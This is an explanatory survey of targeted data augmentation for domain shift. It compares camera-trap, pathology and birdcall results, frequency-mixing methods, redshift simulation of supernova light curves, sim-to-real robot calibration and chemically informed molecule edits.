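Gao and colleagues compiled BirdCalls from published recordings made in the north-eastern United States, the south-western Amazon Basin and Hawaii. It has 4,897 five-second clips from twelve microphones, and each clip records either one of 31 bird species or no bird. The training set has 2,089 clips from nine microphones, and the out-of-domain test set has 724 clips from the other three. Software turns each clip into a spectrogram, an image with time along one axis and pitch along the other, so that an ordinary image classifier can identify the bird.

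The microphones differ in model, low-level noise and gain, which is how strongly they amplify sound. These differences are unrelated to which bird is calling, but other background sounds are related to it because they indicate the habitat. For example, some insects in the Amazon recordings are absent from the other two regions, and the three regions share hardly any bird species.

Copy-Paste + Jitter (Region) uses boxes that experts drew around each bird call in the original recordings to mark its time and pitch. It copies the contents of a box, pastes them onto a birdless recording from the same region, and then shifts the colours of the spectrogram to imitate other gain settings. It therefore needs the boxes and the region of every microphone.

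A low score on the three test microphones could also mean that their recordings are difficult for any classifier. To check this, Gao and colleagues trained one model on 365 clips from the test microphones and compared it with a model trained on the original nine microphones. On the remaining test clips, the first model scored 51.9 and the second 23.9, so most of the difficulty comes from the change of microphone and location.

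### Results against other methods

The scores for BirdCalls and iWildCam are macro F1 scores. For one species, let $TP$ be the number of correct identifications, $FP$ the number of times the classifier named that species wrongly, and $FN$ the number of times it missed it. The species' F1 score is

$$F_1=\frac{2\,TP}{2\,TP+FP+FN},$$

and macro F1 is the plain average over all species. Suppose 95 of 100 photographs show impala and 5 show leopards. A classifier that always answers "impala" has an accuracy of 95%, but its F1 score is 0.97 for impala and 0 for leopards, so its macro F1 is only 0.49. The measure suits datasets in which a few species account for most of the examples. Camelyon17 has equal numbers of tumour and healthy patches, so accuracy is adequate there.

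Gao and colleagues compared their augmentations with training without augmentation, with generic augmentations, and with several methods that try to make a network ignore all differences between domains. They allowed ten tuning runs for each method. For iWildCam and Camelyon17 they tuned on additional cameras and an additional hospital that were in neither the training nor the test data. For BirdCalls they tuned on clips from the training microphones. These are the out-of-domain results from 2023, in per cent:

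| Dataset and measure | No augmentation | Best competing method | Targeted augmentation |
|---|---|---|---|
| iWildCam, macro F1 | 30.2 | 33.3 (RandAugment) | 36.5 |
| Camelyon17, accuracy | 65.2 | 75.3 (RandAugment) | 90.5 |
| BirdCalls, macro F1 | 27.8 | 31.8 (random filters) | 37.8 |

RandAugment applies randomly chosen standard edits to an image, and the random filters remove high or low pitches from a recording. Other generic augmentations were less reliable. MixUp, which blends pairs of examples, raised accuracy on Camelyon17 to 69.4% but lowered the iWildCam score to 28.9. SpecAugment, which blanks out parts of a spectrogram, lowered the BirdCalls score to 22.8. The colour jitter in the BirdCalls design scored 26.1 when used alone, which was no improvement, so the gain must come from the pasting or from combining the two.

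In-domain performance improved as well, from 46.5 to 50.2 on iWildCam, from 89.3% to 96.7% on Camelyon17 and from 70.0 to 75.6 on BirdCalls. In the simulations, targeted augmentation slightly reduced in-domain performance when there were few domains. Real networks can memorise training sets the size of these three datasets, and the extra variety probably makes that harder, which would outweigh the reduction.

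The out-of-domain scores are averages over five training runs for iWildCam and twenty for the other two datasets, with standard errors of at most one point for the targeted augmentations. These errors do not reflect the choice of test sites. Camelyon17 has data from five hospitals, with three used for training, one for tuning and only one for testing. The 15-point gain over RandAugment is therefore precise for that one test hospital, but it might be very different at another hospital whose slides are closer in colour to the training slides or further from them.

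### What it is worth to keep the habitat

Gao and colleagues also tested both pasting methods without preserving habitat. On iWildCam, pasting animals onto backgrounds from any training camera gave a score of 34.7, compared with 36.5 for the species rule. On BirdCalls, pasting calls onto recordings from any region gave 33.7, compared with 37.8 for recordings from the same region. Preserving habitat made a larger difference on BirdCalls (4.1 points, compared with 1.8 on iWildCam), which makes sense because knowing the region rules out most of the species.

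Pasting onto random backgrounds, without matching the habitat, kept most of the improvement over unaugmented training (4.5 of 6.3 points on iWildCam and 5.9 of 10.0 on BirdCalls). It also beat every generic augmentation in the comparison. A builder who has outlines of the animals but doesn't know which cameras have similar surroundings can still gain a good deal by pasting.

This is better than the theorems suggest, but they assume unlimited examples. In the simulations with little data and few domains, randomising the robust features as well did help. Gao and colleagues also tuned the probability of pasting between 0.5 and 0.9, so part of the training data still shows animals in their own habitat.

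An in-domain test on BirdCalls would not have shown the value of preserving the habitat. On new clips from the training microphones, pasting across regions scored 76.0 and pasting only within a region scored 75.6.

### Effective robustness

A model can improve on images from new cameras just because it has become better at recognising animals in general. In 2021, Miller and colleagues compared many iWildCam models and found that out-of-domain scores rise with in-domain scores roughly along a straight line. A model's effective robustness is how far its out-of-domain score lies above that line.

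In the comparison by Gao and colleagues, generic augmentations moved models up along the line relating in-domain to out-of-domain scores, while Copy-Paste (Same Y) moved them above it. From unaugmented training to RandAugment, the in-domain score rises by 2.4 points and the out-of-domain score by 3.1. If this ratio held, a model with Copy-Paste's in-domain score would reach about 35.0 on new cameras, whereas Copy-Paste reached 36.5. This estimate is rough because it uses only two models, but it suggests that much of the gain on iWildCam accompanies better recognition in general.

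Effective robustness alone is not a reason to choose a method. Invariant risk minimisation, which is designed to make a network ignore domain differences, scored 39.4 in-domain and 27.8 out-of-domain. It counts as effectively robust because its out-of-domain score is high relative to its in-domain score, but it did worse than unaugmented training on both old and new cameras.

### A larger pretrained model

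The networks in these experiments were small. The one for Camelyon17 started from random weights, and those for the other two datasets had been pretrained on ImageNet. Gao and colleagues also fine-tuned a much larger network, a version of CLIP. Copy-Paste raised its out-of-domain macro F1 on iWildCam from 43.5 to 45.5, and stain jitter raised its accuracy on Camelyon17 from 96.0% to 97.1%.

These gains are smaller than before, partly because CLIP made fewer errors to begin with. On Camelyon17, the improvement of 1.1 points removes more than a quarter of CLIP's errors, whereas stain jitter removed almost three quarters of the errors in the network trained from scratch. Even without targeted augmentation, CLIP did better on both datasets than the small networks did with it. For a builder who can use a larger pretrained model, the choice of model may therefore matter more than the choice of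 augmentation, although a builder can use both.

### Mixing frequencies instead of designing by hand

The hand-made designs depend on animal outlines, a dye matrix or boxes around bird calls, and a new application may have nothing comparable. *Improving Out-of-Domain Robustness with Targeted Augmentation in Frequency and Pixel Spaces*, a 2025 paper from a group in China, proposes a substitute called Frequency-Pixel Connect that applies the same procedure to every dataset.

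It starts from the Fourier transform, which describes an image as a sum of waves. Each wave has an amplitude, which measures its strength, and a phase, which determines where its crests lie. Earlier research had found that the phases contain most of the information about shapes and outlines, whereas the amplitudes mainly reflect low-level appearance. The program takes a training image $x_1$ and an image $x_2$ from another domain and mixes their amplitudes within a square region of the spectrum:

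$$A_{\text{mix}}=(1-\lambda)\,A(x_1)+\lambda\,A(x_2).$$

Here $\lambda$ is a random number. Combining the mixed amplitudes with the phases of $x_1$ gives an image $\hat x_f$ with the outlines of the first image and some of the appearance of the second. Because $\hat x_f$ often contains blurs and artefacts, the program also blends the two original images pixel by pixel with weight $\lambda_1$, then blends the result with $\hat x_f$ with weight $\lambda_2$. The final image keeps the label of $x_1$.

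The pixel blend gave mixed results when used alone. It raised the BirdCalls score from 30.1 to 32.4 but lowered the iWildCam score from 31.2 to 29.1 and accuracy on Camelyon17 from 91.4% to 69.8%. The large drop on Camelyon17 presumably happened because the blend superimposes the cells of one patch on those of another. On the same dataset, mixing only the amplitudes gave 95.3%, and the full method gave 96.3%. The results also depend on $\lambda_1$ and $\lambda_2$, which the builder has to tune.

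The successor to this method, which Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *D-GAP*, describe, replaces the random $\lambda$ with a separate weight for each frequency. The program calculates how strongly the classifier's loss would respond to a small change in each amplitude,

$$G(u,v)=\left|\frac{\partial\,\ell(f(x_1),y)}{\partial A(x_1)(u,v)}\right|,$$

where $u$ and $v$ identify the frequency. It standardises these sensitivities and converts them into weights between 0 and 1 with an S-shaped function, with limits at both ends. If the limits do not intervene, a frequency one standard deviation above the average sensitivity takes 73% of its amplitude from the other image, and one that lies equally far below takes 27%. The purpose is to disturb most the frequencies on which the classifier relies most.

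However, a classifier may be right to rely on a frequency, and Wang and colleagues acknowledge that high sensitivity does not show that a frequency is spurious. To support their approach, they measured how much the most sensitive frequencies of two images overlap. The overlap was larger for images from the same domain but different classes than for images of the same class from different domains, which suggests that these frequencies are related to the domain. But the difference was small. For the top tenth of frequencies in a set of galaxy images, the overlaps were 0.555 and 0.545, respectively. They did not repeat the measurement on cameras, hospitals or microphones.

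The benefit of the guidance is also modest on the three datasets. With a fixed mask that mixes only low frequencies, the method scored 36.0 on iWildCam, 96.1% on Camelyon17 and 38.4 on BirdCalls. Using the sensitivities raised these scores to 36.8, 96.4% and 40.7, but each training step took 90 milliseconds, compared with 24 for ordinary training.

### Where the scores stand

Comparing final scores across these papers can mislead, because the models had different starting points. The table gives each out-of-domain score without the augmentation and with it:

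| Method | iWildCam, macro F1 | Camelyon17, accuracy | BirdCalls, macro F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hand-made augmentation, small network (2023) | 30.2 → 36.5 | 65.2 → 90.5 | 27.8 → 37.8 |
| Hand-made augmentation, CLIP (2023) | 43.5 → 45.5 | 96.0 → 97.1 | not tested |
| Frequency-Pixel Connect (May 2025) | 31.2 → 36.3 | 91.4 → 96.3 | 30.1 → 38.3 |
| D-GAP (November 2025) | 31.2 → 36.8 | 91.4 → 96.4 | 30.1 → 40.7 |

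On Camelyon17, D-GAP scores almost six points higher than stain jitter did in 2023. But pretraining on unlabelled slides had already brought D-GAP's network to 91.4%, more than stain jitter achieved with a network trained from scratch. On the other two datasets, the automatic methods improve on unaugmented training by about as much as the hand-made ones. The 2023 results with CLIP are higher than those of either automatic method on the two datasets where they can be compared, but they used a much larger network.

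Wang and colleagues also compare D-GAP with hand-made augmentations applied after pretraining on unlabelled data, and describe D-GAP's results as "superior or comparable". This suggests that a builder without outlines or a dye matrix can do about as well with D-GAP, but it gives little reason to discard a good hand-made design.

One explanation that the two 2025 papers offer for their results is less convincing. It uses connectivity, which measures how often a separate classifier confuses two groups of images, each from one class and one domain. Ideally, an augmentation increases the ratio of connectivity between images of the same class from different domains to connectivity between images that differ in both class and domain. On iWildCam, this ratio rises from 0.33 without augmentation to 4.03 with Copy-Paste and 4.16 with Frequency-Pixel Connect, which is consistent with the good results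 of both augmentations.

On Camelyon17 the measure fails for the hand-made design. The formula that the papers cite predicts that accuracy rises with this ratio and with a second one, which concerns different classes in the same domain. Stain jitter lowers the first ratio from 7.50 to 7.25 and the second from 94.5 to 29.0, so the formula predicts a loss, but Gao and colleagues found a gain of 25 points. The denominators of these ratios are confusion rates of 0.4% or less, so the ratios are very sensitive to small errors.

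### What the automatic methods still assume

Wang and colleagues call D-GAP "dataset-agnostic", but the builder must still know which domain each training image comes from to pair it with images from other domains. The method also assumes that domains differ mainly in the amplitudes and that the label depends mainly on the phases. This is plausible for stain colours, but it would be a poor assumption for two bird species that differ mostly in plumage colour, because mixing amplitudes could change the correct label.

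D-GAP also has no equivalent of the species rule or the region rule. The partner image can come from any other training domain, so an elephant in a savanna may take on some of the look of a Guatemalan forest. Gao and colleagues found that ignoring habitat lowered performance by two to four points. The D-GAP ablations do not test restricting partners to similar habitats, which might improve the method further.

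Both automatic methods also use data from outside the training domains to choose their settings. These data are labelled examples from additional cameras for iWildCam and from an additional hospital for Camelyon17, as in the experiments of Gao and colleagues.

All the labelled galaxy images came from one telescope, so there was no other training domain to mix them with. Wang and colleagues instead mixed them with unlabelled test images from a second telescope. Accuracy on the second telescope's images rose from 54.3% to 83.4%, the largest improvement in either 2025 paper, but the method required images from the same telescope used for testing.

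## Simulating a known change in a measured quantity

Copy-paste and stain jitter vary a feature at random because nobody knows what the next camera or laboratory will be like. Sometimes, though, the builder knows that the target data differ from the source data mainly in one measurable quantity, such as how far away an object is. A program can then change each training example so that this quantity takes values common in the target data.

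### The four-step recipe

Qu and Xie describe a general procedure for a builder who has labelled source data and unlabelled target data:

1. Choose a quantity $z$ whose value is known for every input and on which source and target largely differ.
2. Fit a distribution $\hat p(z'|z)$ to the target data. It gives the new values $z'$ that an input with value $z$ may receive.
3. Build a transformation $T(x'|x,z')$ that turns an input $x$ into a version $x'$ with the value $z'$.
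4. For each training example, draw $z'$ and then draw $x'$.

Together these steps define the augmentation distribution

$$A(x'|x)=\sum_{z'}T(x'|x,z')\,\hat p(z'|z).$$

None of the steps requires target labels. The third requires domain knowledge, because the designer must know how the same input would have looked with another value of $z$. The designs for cameras and hospitals also fit this description, with the background or the stain colour as $z$, but they draw $z'$ without using information about the target.

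### Near objects with labels, far objects without

The main example in *Connect Later* comes from astronomy. The Vera C. Rubin Observatory's survey photographs the sky repeatedly through six colour filters. For a changing object such as a supernova (an exploding star), the photographs give a light curve, the object's brightness over time through each filter. To be confident of the object's type, astronomers need a spectrum, which measures brightness at much finer wavelength intervals than the filters do. Spectra require long exposures, so astronomers usually take them only of bright, nearby objects.

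For a public competition in 2018, astronomers simulated light curves for about 3.5 million objects, of which 7,846 have labels. The median redshift, a measure of distance, is 0.18 for the labelled objects and 0.43 for the full set. Qu and Xie built two tasks from these data. In AstroClassification, a network chooses among 14 types of object, and in Redshifts, it estimates the redshift. They trained on 6,274 labelled objects, tested on 782 others, and measured out-of-domain performance on 10,000 objects drawn at random from the unlabelled set.

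### What redshift does to a light curve

The expansion of the universe stretches light as it travels, so light from an object at redshift $z$ arrives with $1+z$ times its original wavelength. Durations stretch by the same factor, so a supernova that fades in 20 days appears to take 24 days at $z=0.2$ and 30 at $z=0.5$. Objects at higher redshift are also further away, so they look fainter.

Moving an object from $z$ to $z'$ thus stretches its light curve by $s=(1+z')/(1+z)$. If $F(t,w)$ is its original brightness at time $t$ and wavelength $w$, its brightness at the new redshift is

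$$F'(t,w)=10^{-0.4\,[\mu(z')-\mu(z)]}\;F\!\left(\frac{t}{s},\frac{w}{s}\right).$$

Here $\mu$ is the distance modulus, a logarithmic measure of distance, and the power of ten makes brightness fall with the square of distance. The factor in Qu and Xie's appendix has no minus sign, presumably because of a misprint, since without it distant objects would become brighter.

Moving a simulated supernova from $z=0.2$ to $z'=0.5$ stretches its wavelengths and durations by a factor of $s=1.5/1.2=1.25$. A band at 625 nanometres now receives the light that used to arrive at 500 nanometres, and a 20-day rise takes 25 days. Under standard assumptions about the expansion of the universe, its luminosity distance is 2.9 times as large, so it appears about one eighth as bright.

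This transformation preserves the label in AstroClassification, since a supernova has the same type at any distance. In Redshifts it changes the label, so each copy must be relabelled with $z'$. The augmentation can therefore move the distribution of labels towards the target, which it could not do if every copy kept its original label.

### Filling in the missing measurements

The formula needs $F$ at any time and wavelength, but a telescope measures each object only on scattered nights and in a few bands at a time. In *Avocado*, Boone (2019) solved this with a Gaussian process, and Qu and Xie adapted his method.

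A Gaussian process treats the brightness at any set of points as jointly normal, with a correlation that weakens as the points move apart. Given the measurements, it yields a best estimate and an uncertainty at every other point. Boone uses the covariance

$$k=\alpha^2\,m\!\left(\frac{|t_1-t_2|}{l_t}\right)m\!\left(\frac{|w_1-w_2|}{l_w}\right),\qquad m(r)=(1+\sqrt3\,r)\,e^{-\sqrt3\,r},$$

where $\alpha$ sets the size of the fluctuations and $l_t$ and $l_w$ set how quickly the correlation fades. The program fits $\alpha$ and $l_t$ separately for each object. Six bands are too few to fit $l_w$ reliably, so Boone fixes it at 600 nanometres. At any one moment, the model then assumes a correlation of 0.95 between brightnesses 125 nanometres apart and 0.48 between those 600 nanometres apart. A measurement in one band therefore helps to estimate the brightness in a neighbouring band that the telescope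 skipped that night.

Boone uses the best estimate rather than random curves from the fitted process. He attributes the uncertainty to poor measurement, not to real variation between supernovae, and adds it to the stated error of each new data point.

The copies also have to look as if the telescope had observed them. The program deletes a long block of observations to imitate the months when that part of the sky is not visible, removes at least another tenth at random, and adds noise at levels estimated from the target data. It keeps a copy only if at least two of its measurements stand out clearly from the noise, because the telescope would not have detected a fainter object. The unlabelled target data help here too, since they show how often and how precisely the telescope measures faint objects.

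Boone made 591,410 training light curves, about 75 for each labelled object. When he split the data for validation, he kept all copies of each object in the same part so that the classifier would not be tested on near-duplicates of its training examples.

### Which new redshifts to allow

The sampling rule in both papers draws $z'$ between

$$0.95\,z\qquad\text{and}\qquad\min\big(1.5\,(1+z)-1,\;5z\big).$$

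For $z=0.2$, the lower limit is $0.95\times0.2=0.19$. The upper limit is the smaller of $1.5\times1.2-1=0.8$ and $5\times0.2=1.0$, so new redshifts range from 0.19 to 0.8. The distribution is log-uniform, so a value between 0.2 and 0.4 is as likely as one between 0.4 and 0.8, because both intervals span a factor of two.

The lower limit keeps the program from moving a faint object much closer, which would magnify the uncertainty of the fitted curve. The limit of $5z$ keeps it from generating many objects too faint to detect. The remaining limit, which keeps $s$ below 1.5, restricts how far the Gaussian process has to extrapolate. To fill the bluest bands of a distant copy, the program needs the original object's brightness at even shorter wavelengths, where the telescope measured nothing.

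Boone has evidence that careless extrapolation worsens a classifier's performance. His classifier beat more than a thousand other teams to win the competition with a version that could move objects to any redshift. That version scored 0.680 on the competition's loss, where lower is better. A later version scored 0.649, and he attributes the improvement mainly to limiting the redshifts and including the uncertainty of the fitted curves.

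The limits also make very near objects of little use as templates. A supernova at $z=0.05$ can be moved no further than $z=0.25$. Boone therefore suggests that astronomers use their limited telescope time to take spectra of many well-observed objects at intermediate redshifts, rather than of a sample that represents the whole survey. This reverses the usual advice and depends on the transformation being accurate.

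### Covering the target or matching it

The log-uniform rule covers the target's range of redshifts but only roughly matches their distribution. A close match would require the redshift distribution of each type of object, and Boone notes that supernova rates beyond redshift 1 are uncertain by about 50%. *Impact of Rubin Observatory cadence choices on supernovae photometric classification (2022)* matches the redshifts for each type, as well as the frequency and precision of the observations, but it uses simulated surveys.

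If the distributions do not match, redshift can become a misleading feature. Around redshift 0.8, nearly 70% of the objects in the simulated survey are type Ia supernovae, which astronomers use to measure cosmic distances. A classifier can learn to guess this type whenever an object looks that far away. Boone found that such a classifier identified 80% of the type Ia supernovae at redshift 0.8 but missed most of the nearest ones.

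He corrected this by weighting the training examples so that every type had the same distribution of redshifts. The share identified at low redshifts then stayed near 70%, and it hardly changed when he removed many of the near or far type Ia supernovae from the training set. However, the average loss rose from 0.468 to 0.510, because some types are more common at certain distances and the weighted classifier no longer uses this. Whether to keep such a clue depends on how much one trusts it to hold in the target data, as with habitat in camera-trap photographs. A cosmologist who needs comparable errors at all distances has good reason to discard it.

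### Results on the telescope data

Qu and Xie pretrained their network on unlabelled light curves. They hid 60% of the measurements in each curve and trained the network to reconstruct them. They then fine-tuned it on labelled objects, with or without redshifting. The table gives accuracy in per cent for AstroClassification and the root mean squared error for Redshifts, averaged over five runs:

| Training | Classification, in-domain | Classification, out-of-domain | Redshift error, in-domain | Redshift error, out-of-domain |
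|---|---|---|---|---|
| Labelled data only | 71.6 | 61.3 | 0.274 | 0.320 |
| With redshifting | 68.8 | 67.5 | 0.310 | 0.286 |
| With pretraining | 78.8 | 67.8 | 0.246 | 0.277 |
| With both | 80.5 | 79.9 | 0.256 | 0.247 |

In classification, redshifting and pretraining each add a little over 6 points out-of-domain, but together they add almost 19, so each makes the other more effective. In redshift estimation, redshifting lowers the error by 0.034, pretraining by 0.043, and both together by 0.073, so their effects roughly add up.

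Redshifting without pretraining made the network worse on nearby objects in both tasks. Qu and Xie attribute the drop in classification accuracy, from 71.6% to 68.8%, to the strength of the augmentation, but another comparison in their paper casts doubt on this. The network with redshifting alone reached 77.9% on nearby objects when they trained all its parameters together from the start, but only 65.7% when they trained the prediction head first. They do not explain how these figures relate to the 68.8%. This network's accuracy on distant objects was between 67% and 69% in every version, so the benefit for distant objects is better established than the harm for nearby ones.

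The earlier Avocado system scored 77.4% on the distant objects, but it also trained on redshifted copies, so its score is not a baseline for training without them. It used decision trees and 41 features that Boone had selected with expert knowledge, such as the time a supernova takes to brighten. With the same kind of augmentation, a network trained from random weights scored ten points lower than Avocado, while a pretrained network scored higher. Tripling the number of parameters raised the out-of-domain accuracy slightly further, to 80.6%.

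The unlabelled target data were less helpful in self-training. The network trained with redshifting labelled the distant objects, and a new network then also trained on these guesses. The new network scored 65.2%, below the 67.5% of the network that made the guesses.

### Target inputs that no transformation reaches

*Connect Later* explains in an appendix why the combination can succeed where each part fails, using a toy example adapted from *Connect, Not Collapse* (Shen, Jones and colleagues, 2022). The example has inputs numbered 1 to 8. The odd ones belong to one class and the even ones to the other. Inputs 1 and 2 are labelled source data, and inputs 3 to 8 are unlabelled target data.

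Pretraining with generic augmentations links two inputs if their augmented copies often look alike, and it gives strongly linked inputs similar embeddings. Within the target, the strong links join inputs of the same class, so 3, 5 and 7 get similar embeddings, as do 4, 6 and 8. But the links between source and target are misleading, because input 1 looks more like the even target inputs and input 2 looks more like the odd ones. A classifier fitted to the labels of 1 and 2 therefore gets all six target inputs wrong.

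The targeted augmentation turns input 1 into 3 and input 2 into 4, keeping their labels. (Qu and Xie's equation sends 1 to 4 and 2 to 3, which contradicts the labels they assign, but their argument works with the pairs used here.) Without pretraining, the augmented training data determine the labels of 3 and 4 but not those of 5, 6, 7 and 8, because the augmentation never produces those four inputs from the source data. A classifier can therefore fit the training data perfectly and still misclassify all four, an error of two thirds. This is the worst case, since guessing randomly on those four would give an average error of one third.

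With both methods, the augmentation gives input 3 the correct label. Because pretraining has already placed 5 and 7 close to 3, the classifier gives them the same label. The even inputs get their correct label from 4 in the same way, so the error is zero.

Shen and colleagues found that features from this kind of pretraining can differ substantially between the source and target domains and still transfer, because the network represents class and domain separately.

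The four unreachable inputs have real counterparts in astronomy. If every labelled object of a type is very near, the limit on $z'$ prevents redshifting from producing distant ones. Boone also points out that his method only produces new views of objects already in the training set, so it can't produce copies of a rare subtype that has no labelled examples. The makeup of a type can also change with distance. For example, the properties of type Ia supernovae depend on their host galaxies, and galaxies have changed over cosmic time.

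Pretraining can help only if the objects that the augmentation cannot simulate resemble ones that it can. For unusual objects, Boone recommends using the classifier's output to choose which ones astronomers should observe in more detail, so that the next training set includes them.

### When pretraining is nearly enough

Qu and Xie also combined pretraining with the hand-made augmentations for camera traps and tissue slides. The table gives their scores, averaged over 15 runs for iWildCam and 20 for Camelyon17:

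| Training | iWildCam, in-domain | iWildCam, out-of-domain | Camelyon17, in-domain | Camelyon17, out-of-domain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Labelled data only | 46.4 | 30.4 | 89.3 | 65.2 |
| With targeted augmentation | 51.4 | 36.1 | 96.7 | 90.5 |
| With pretraining | 46.4 | 31.2 | 92.3 | 91.4 |
| With both | 51.7 | 36.9 | 98.5 | 94.9 |

On slides from unseen hospitals, pretraining averaged 91.4% and stain jitter 90.5%. Their confidence intervals touch, so neither is clearly better. A builder with many unlabelled slides could have skipped the work on dyes without doing worse on those from unseen hospitals, although stain jitter was better on new slides from the training hospitals. Using both removed about 40% of the errors that remained after pretraining alone.

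For camera traps, by contrast, almost all of the gain comes from pasting animals onto other backgrounds, and pretraining adds less than a point. A fine-tuned CLIP model scored 42.8 on new cameras, and adding copy-paste raised this to 44.2.

Qu and Xie relate the difference between the datasets to the links in the toy example. They estimate these links by measuring connectivity under the generic augmentations used in pretraining. According to Shen and colleagues' theory, labels transfer if groups that differ in both class and domain are confused less often than groups that differ in only one. This condition holds on Camelyon17, where the confusion rate is 0.152 for groups that differ in both, 0.160 for those that differ only in domain and 0.198 for those that differ only in class. It fails on iWildCam, where the rate is 0.076 for groups that differ in both and 0.071 for those that differ only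 in class.

These margins are small, and the measure does not predict how much pretraining helps. AstroClassification, with rates of 0.097, 0.287 and 0.159, satisfies the condition by a wider margin than Camelyon17, but it gained 7 points from pretraining, while Camelyon17 gained 26. It is safer to fine-tune a pretrained network without the augmentation first and test it on a held-out domain.

### Fitting a simulator to a few real runs

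Engineers use a version of this recipe in robotics, where they can't measure $z$ directly. They often train a robot's controller in a simulator because practice on real hardware is slow and expensive. The simulator is the source and the real robot is the target. Here $z$ is a list of simulator settings, such as the friction of a handle or the stiffness of a rope, and the transformation is a change to those settings. The engineer has to infer suitable values from the robot's movements.

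A common approach, domain randomisation, trains the controller on many random settings in the hope that reality falls among them. If the range is too wide, the controller may fail to learn the task. Chebotar, Handa and colleagues (2018), in *Closing the Sim-to-Real Loop*, trained a simulated arm to open a drawer while varying the sideways position of the cabinet. The arm learned the task when the position had a standard deviation of 2 centimetres, but at 10 centimetres it reached the handle without pulling the drawer open. In another task, wide ranges produced pegs that were too large for their holes.

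Their method, SimOpt, starts with a narrow normal distribution $p_\phi$ over the settings $\xi$ and moves it towards the real robot in rounds. In each round the program trains a controller on the current distribution, and the team runs it three times on the real robot. The program then runs the same controller in simulation under thousands of sampled settings and chooses the new distribution by solving

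$$\min_{\phi}\;\mathbb{E}_{\xi\sim p_\phi}\big[D(\tau_\xi,\tau_{\text{real}})\big]\quad\text{subject to}\quad \mathrm{KL}\big(p_\phi\,\|\,p_{\phi_{\text{old}}}\big)\le\epsilon.$$

Here $D$ adds up the differences between the simulated movement $\tau_\xi$ and the real movement $\tau_{\text{real}}$. The constraint limits the Kullback–Leibler divergence from the old distribution, because the current controller was trained only on settings from that distribution.

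Chebotar and colleagues tested this on two real robots. One had to swing a peg on a soft rope into a slanted hole. It missed at first, but after two rounds, which used six real runs for fitting, it succeeded in 90% of 20 trials. The other opened a cabinet drawer in all 20 trials after a single round. They do not report real-robot success rates for ordinary randomisation, so we can't tell from these trials how much the method improves on it.

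Rizvi and Tomar (2026), in *How Should a Simulation-to-Reality Transfer Budget Be Spent?*, compared measurement with randomisation by varying the number of measuring runs and the width of the range of random settings used to train a pendulum controller. A few measuring runs closed most of the performance gap. Once any measurements were available, controllers trained at the estimated settings did better than those trained on a wider band around them. Wide randomisation did not make up for missing measurements, even when its range included the true system.

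Their "real" pendulum was also a simulation, with hidden settings. A real robot may have play in its joints or other behaviour that no setting of the simulator reproduces, and some randomisation could be more useful there than it was in this experiment. Rizvi and Tomar recommend measuring what one can and randomising only what remains uncertain.

*AdaDexTrack (2026)* similarly combines calibration with randomisation, using a real arm and hand. Its developers moved each joint back and forth with a series of commands, replayed the commands in simulation, and adjusted each joint's simulated stiffness and damping until the movements agreed. They still randomised the dynamics during training, with a larger range for the mass, friction and bounciness of the objects the hand would hold.

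Simulated movements can match the recorded ones even when the fitted settings are wrong. In the peg task, Chebotar and colleagues found that more damping could offset too much compliance in the joints, so different combinations of the two produce similar movements. The wrong combination may fit the recorded runs but fail in a new task. *Informationally Decoupled Trajectory Design for Sim-to-Real System Identification (2026)* addresses this by designing exploratory movements in which every setting has a distinct effect. In simulated tests on a four-legged robot, a humanoid and a small drone, this improved the estimates and the performance of the resulting controllers. The fitted simulator also reproduced the motion of a real humanoid more closely.

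A fitted simulator describes the robot and its surroundings at the time of measurement. *Phys2Real (2025)* criticises such models for being unable to adapt when conditions change, and randomised controllers for tending to settle on average behaviour that suits no object especially well. It instead proposes a controller that takes the physical settings as an extra input and updates its estimate of them while it works.

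## Editing molecules and user histories

A supernova's type doesn't depend on its distance, so a program can simulate it at a different distance and keep the same label. Editing a molecule, however, may change its label. Replacing one atom can make an effective drug useless, and chemists have no formula for predicting which replacements will do so. Editing shopping histories poses a similar problem, because changing one item can change which product the shopper would plausibly choose next.

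### Molecules as graphs

Programs that predict a molecule's properties often represent it as a graph, with atoms as nodes and bonds as edges. A graph neural network gives each atom a vector and updates it in several rounds, each time combining it with the vectors of neighbouring atoms. Averaging the final vectors gives an embedding of the whole molecule. The label might be whether the molecule is toxic or whether it binds to a certain protein.

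A molecule's scaffold is its core ring structure, to which smaller groups of atoms attach. Chemists keep making molecules with new scaffolds, so a model trained on past molecules will be used on scaffolds that were not in its training data. Researchers imitate this shift with a scaffold split, which *On the Safety of Graph Representation Learning* (2026) describes. They extract each molecule's scaffold by a standard procedure, group molecules with the same scaffold, and assign each group as a whole to training, validation or testing.

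Molecules can also differ in size. Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *A Survey of Deep Graph Learning under Distribution Shifts*, treat a change in the number of nodes as its own kind of covariate shift. The molecular benchmarks below create this shift by putting large molecules in the training set and small ones in the test set.

### Random edits and chemical rules

The simplest augmentations for graphs delete random nodes, add or remove random edges, cut out a random piece, or mask some of the information about nodes and edges. *MoCL* (Sun, Xing and colleagues, 2021) shows what these do to aspirin. Masking leaves the molecule itself unchanged, but the other three alter it. Deleting one carbon atom breaks its ring and leaves a chain. Rewiring a bond can create a five-membered ring with quite different properties. Cutting out a piece can leave methyl acetate, a fragment that also occurs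 in vitamin C and digitoxin, whose biological effects differ from aspirin's.

*Structural Hierarchy and Geometry in Molecular Representation Learning* (2026) reports that stronger random edits fragmented molecular graphs more, with 25% edits worse than 15%. Masking bond information kept the graphs connected at every strength.

Sun and colleagues replace random edits with substitutions that medicinal chemists already use. Each swaps a group of atoms for a bioisostere, a different group that roughly preserves the molecule's physical or chemical properties. For example, one rule replaces a carboxylic acid group with a ring of one carbon and four nitrogen atoms. The team compiled 218 such rules and added 12 that attach or remove small carbon groups. The program picks a rule that applies to the molecule, lists all the molecules the rule could produce, and chooses one at random. It can repeat this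 several times, checking each time which rules still apply.

The method uses the edited molecules without labels, for contrastive pretraining, which pulls together the embeddings of two copies of one molecule and pushes apart those of different molecules. If $z_i^1$ and $z_i^2$ are the embeddings of the two copies of molecule $i$, $s$ measures their similarity and $\tau$ is a constant, the loss for the first copy is

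$$-\log\frac{\exp\!\big(s(z_i^1,z_i^2)/\tau\big)}{\sum_{j\ne i}\exp\!\big(s(z_i^1,z_j^2)/\tau\big)}.$$

Minimising this loss teaches the network to ignore whatever the edits change, and a harmful edit teaches it to ignore something that matters.

Sun and colleagues tested the embeddings on seven datasets by training a simple classifier on top of them. They measured AUC, the probability that the classifier scores a random positive example above a random negative one, so 50% is no better than guessing. The average AUC was 76.3% with chemical substitutions, 74.0% with masking, and between 69.4% and 70.5% with each of the other random edits. Combining substitutions with masking gave 77.3%. When they instead fine-tuned the whole network on about 100 labelled molecules per dataset, substitutions averaged 66.2%, and the random edits averaged between 63.2% and 64.4%.

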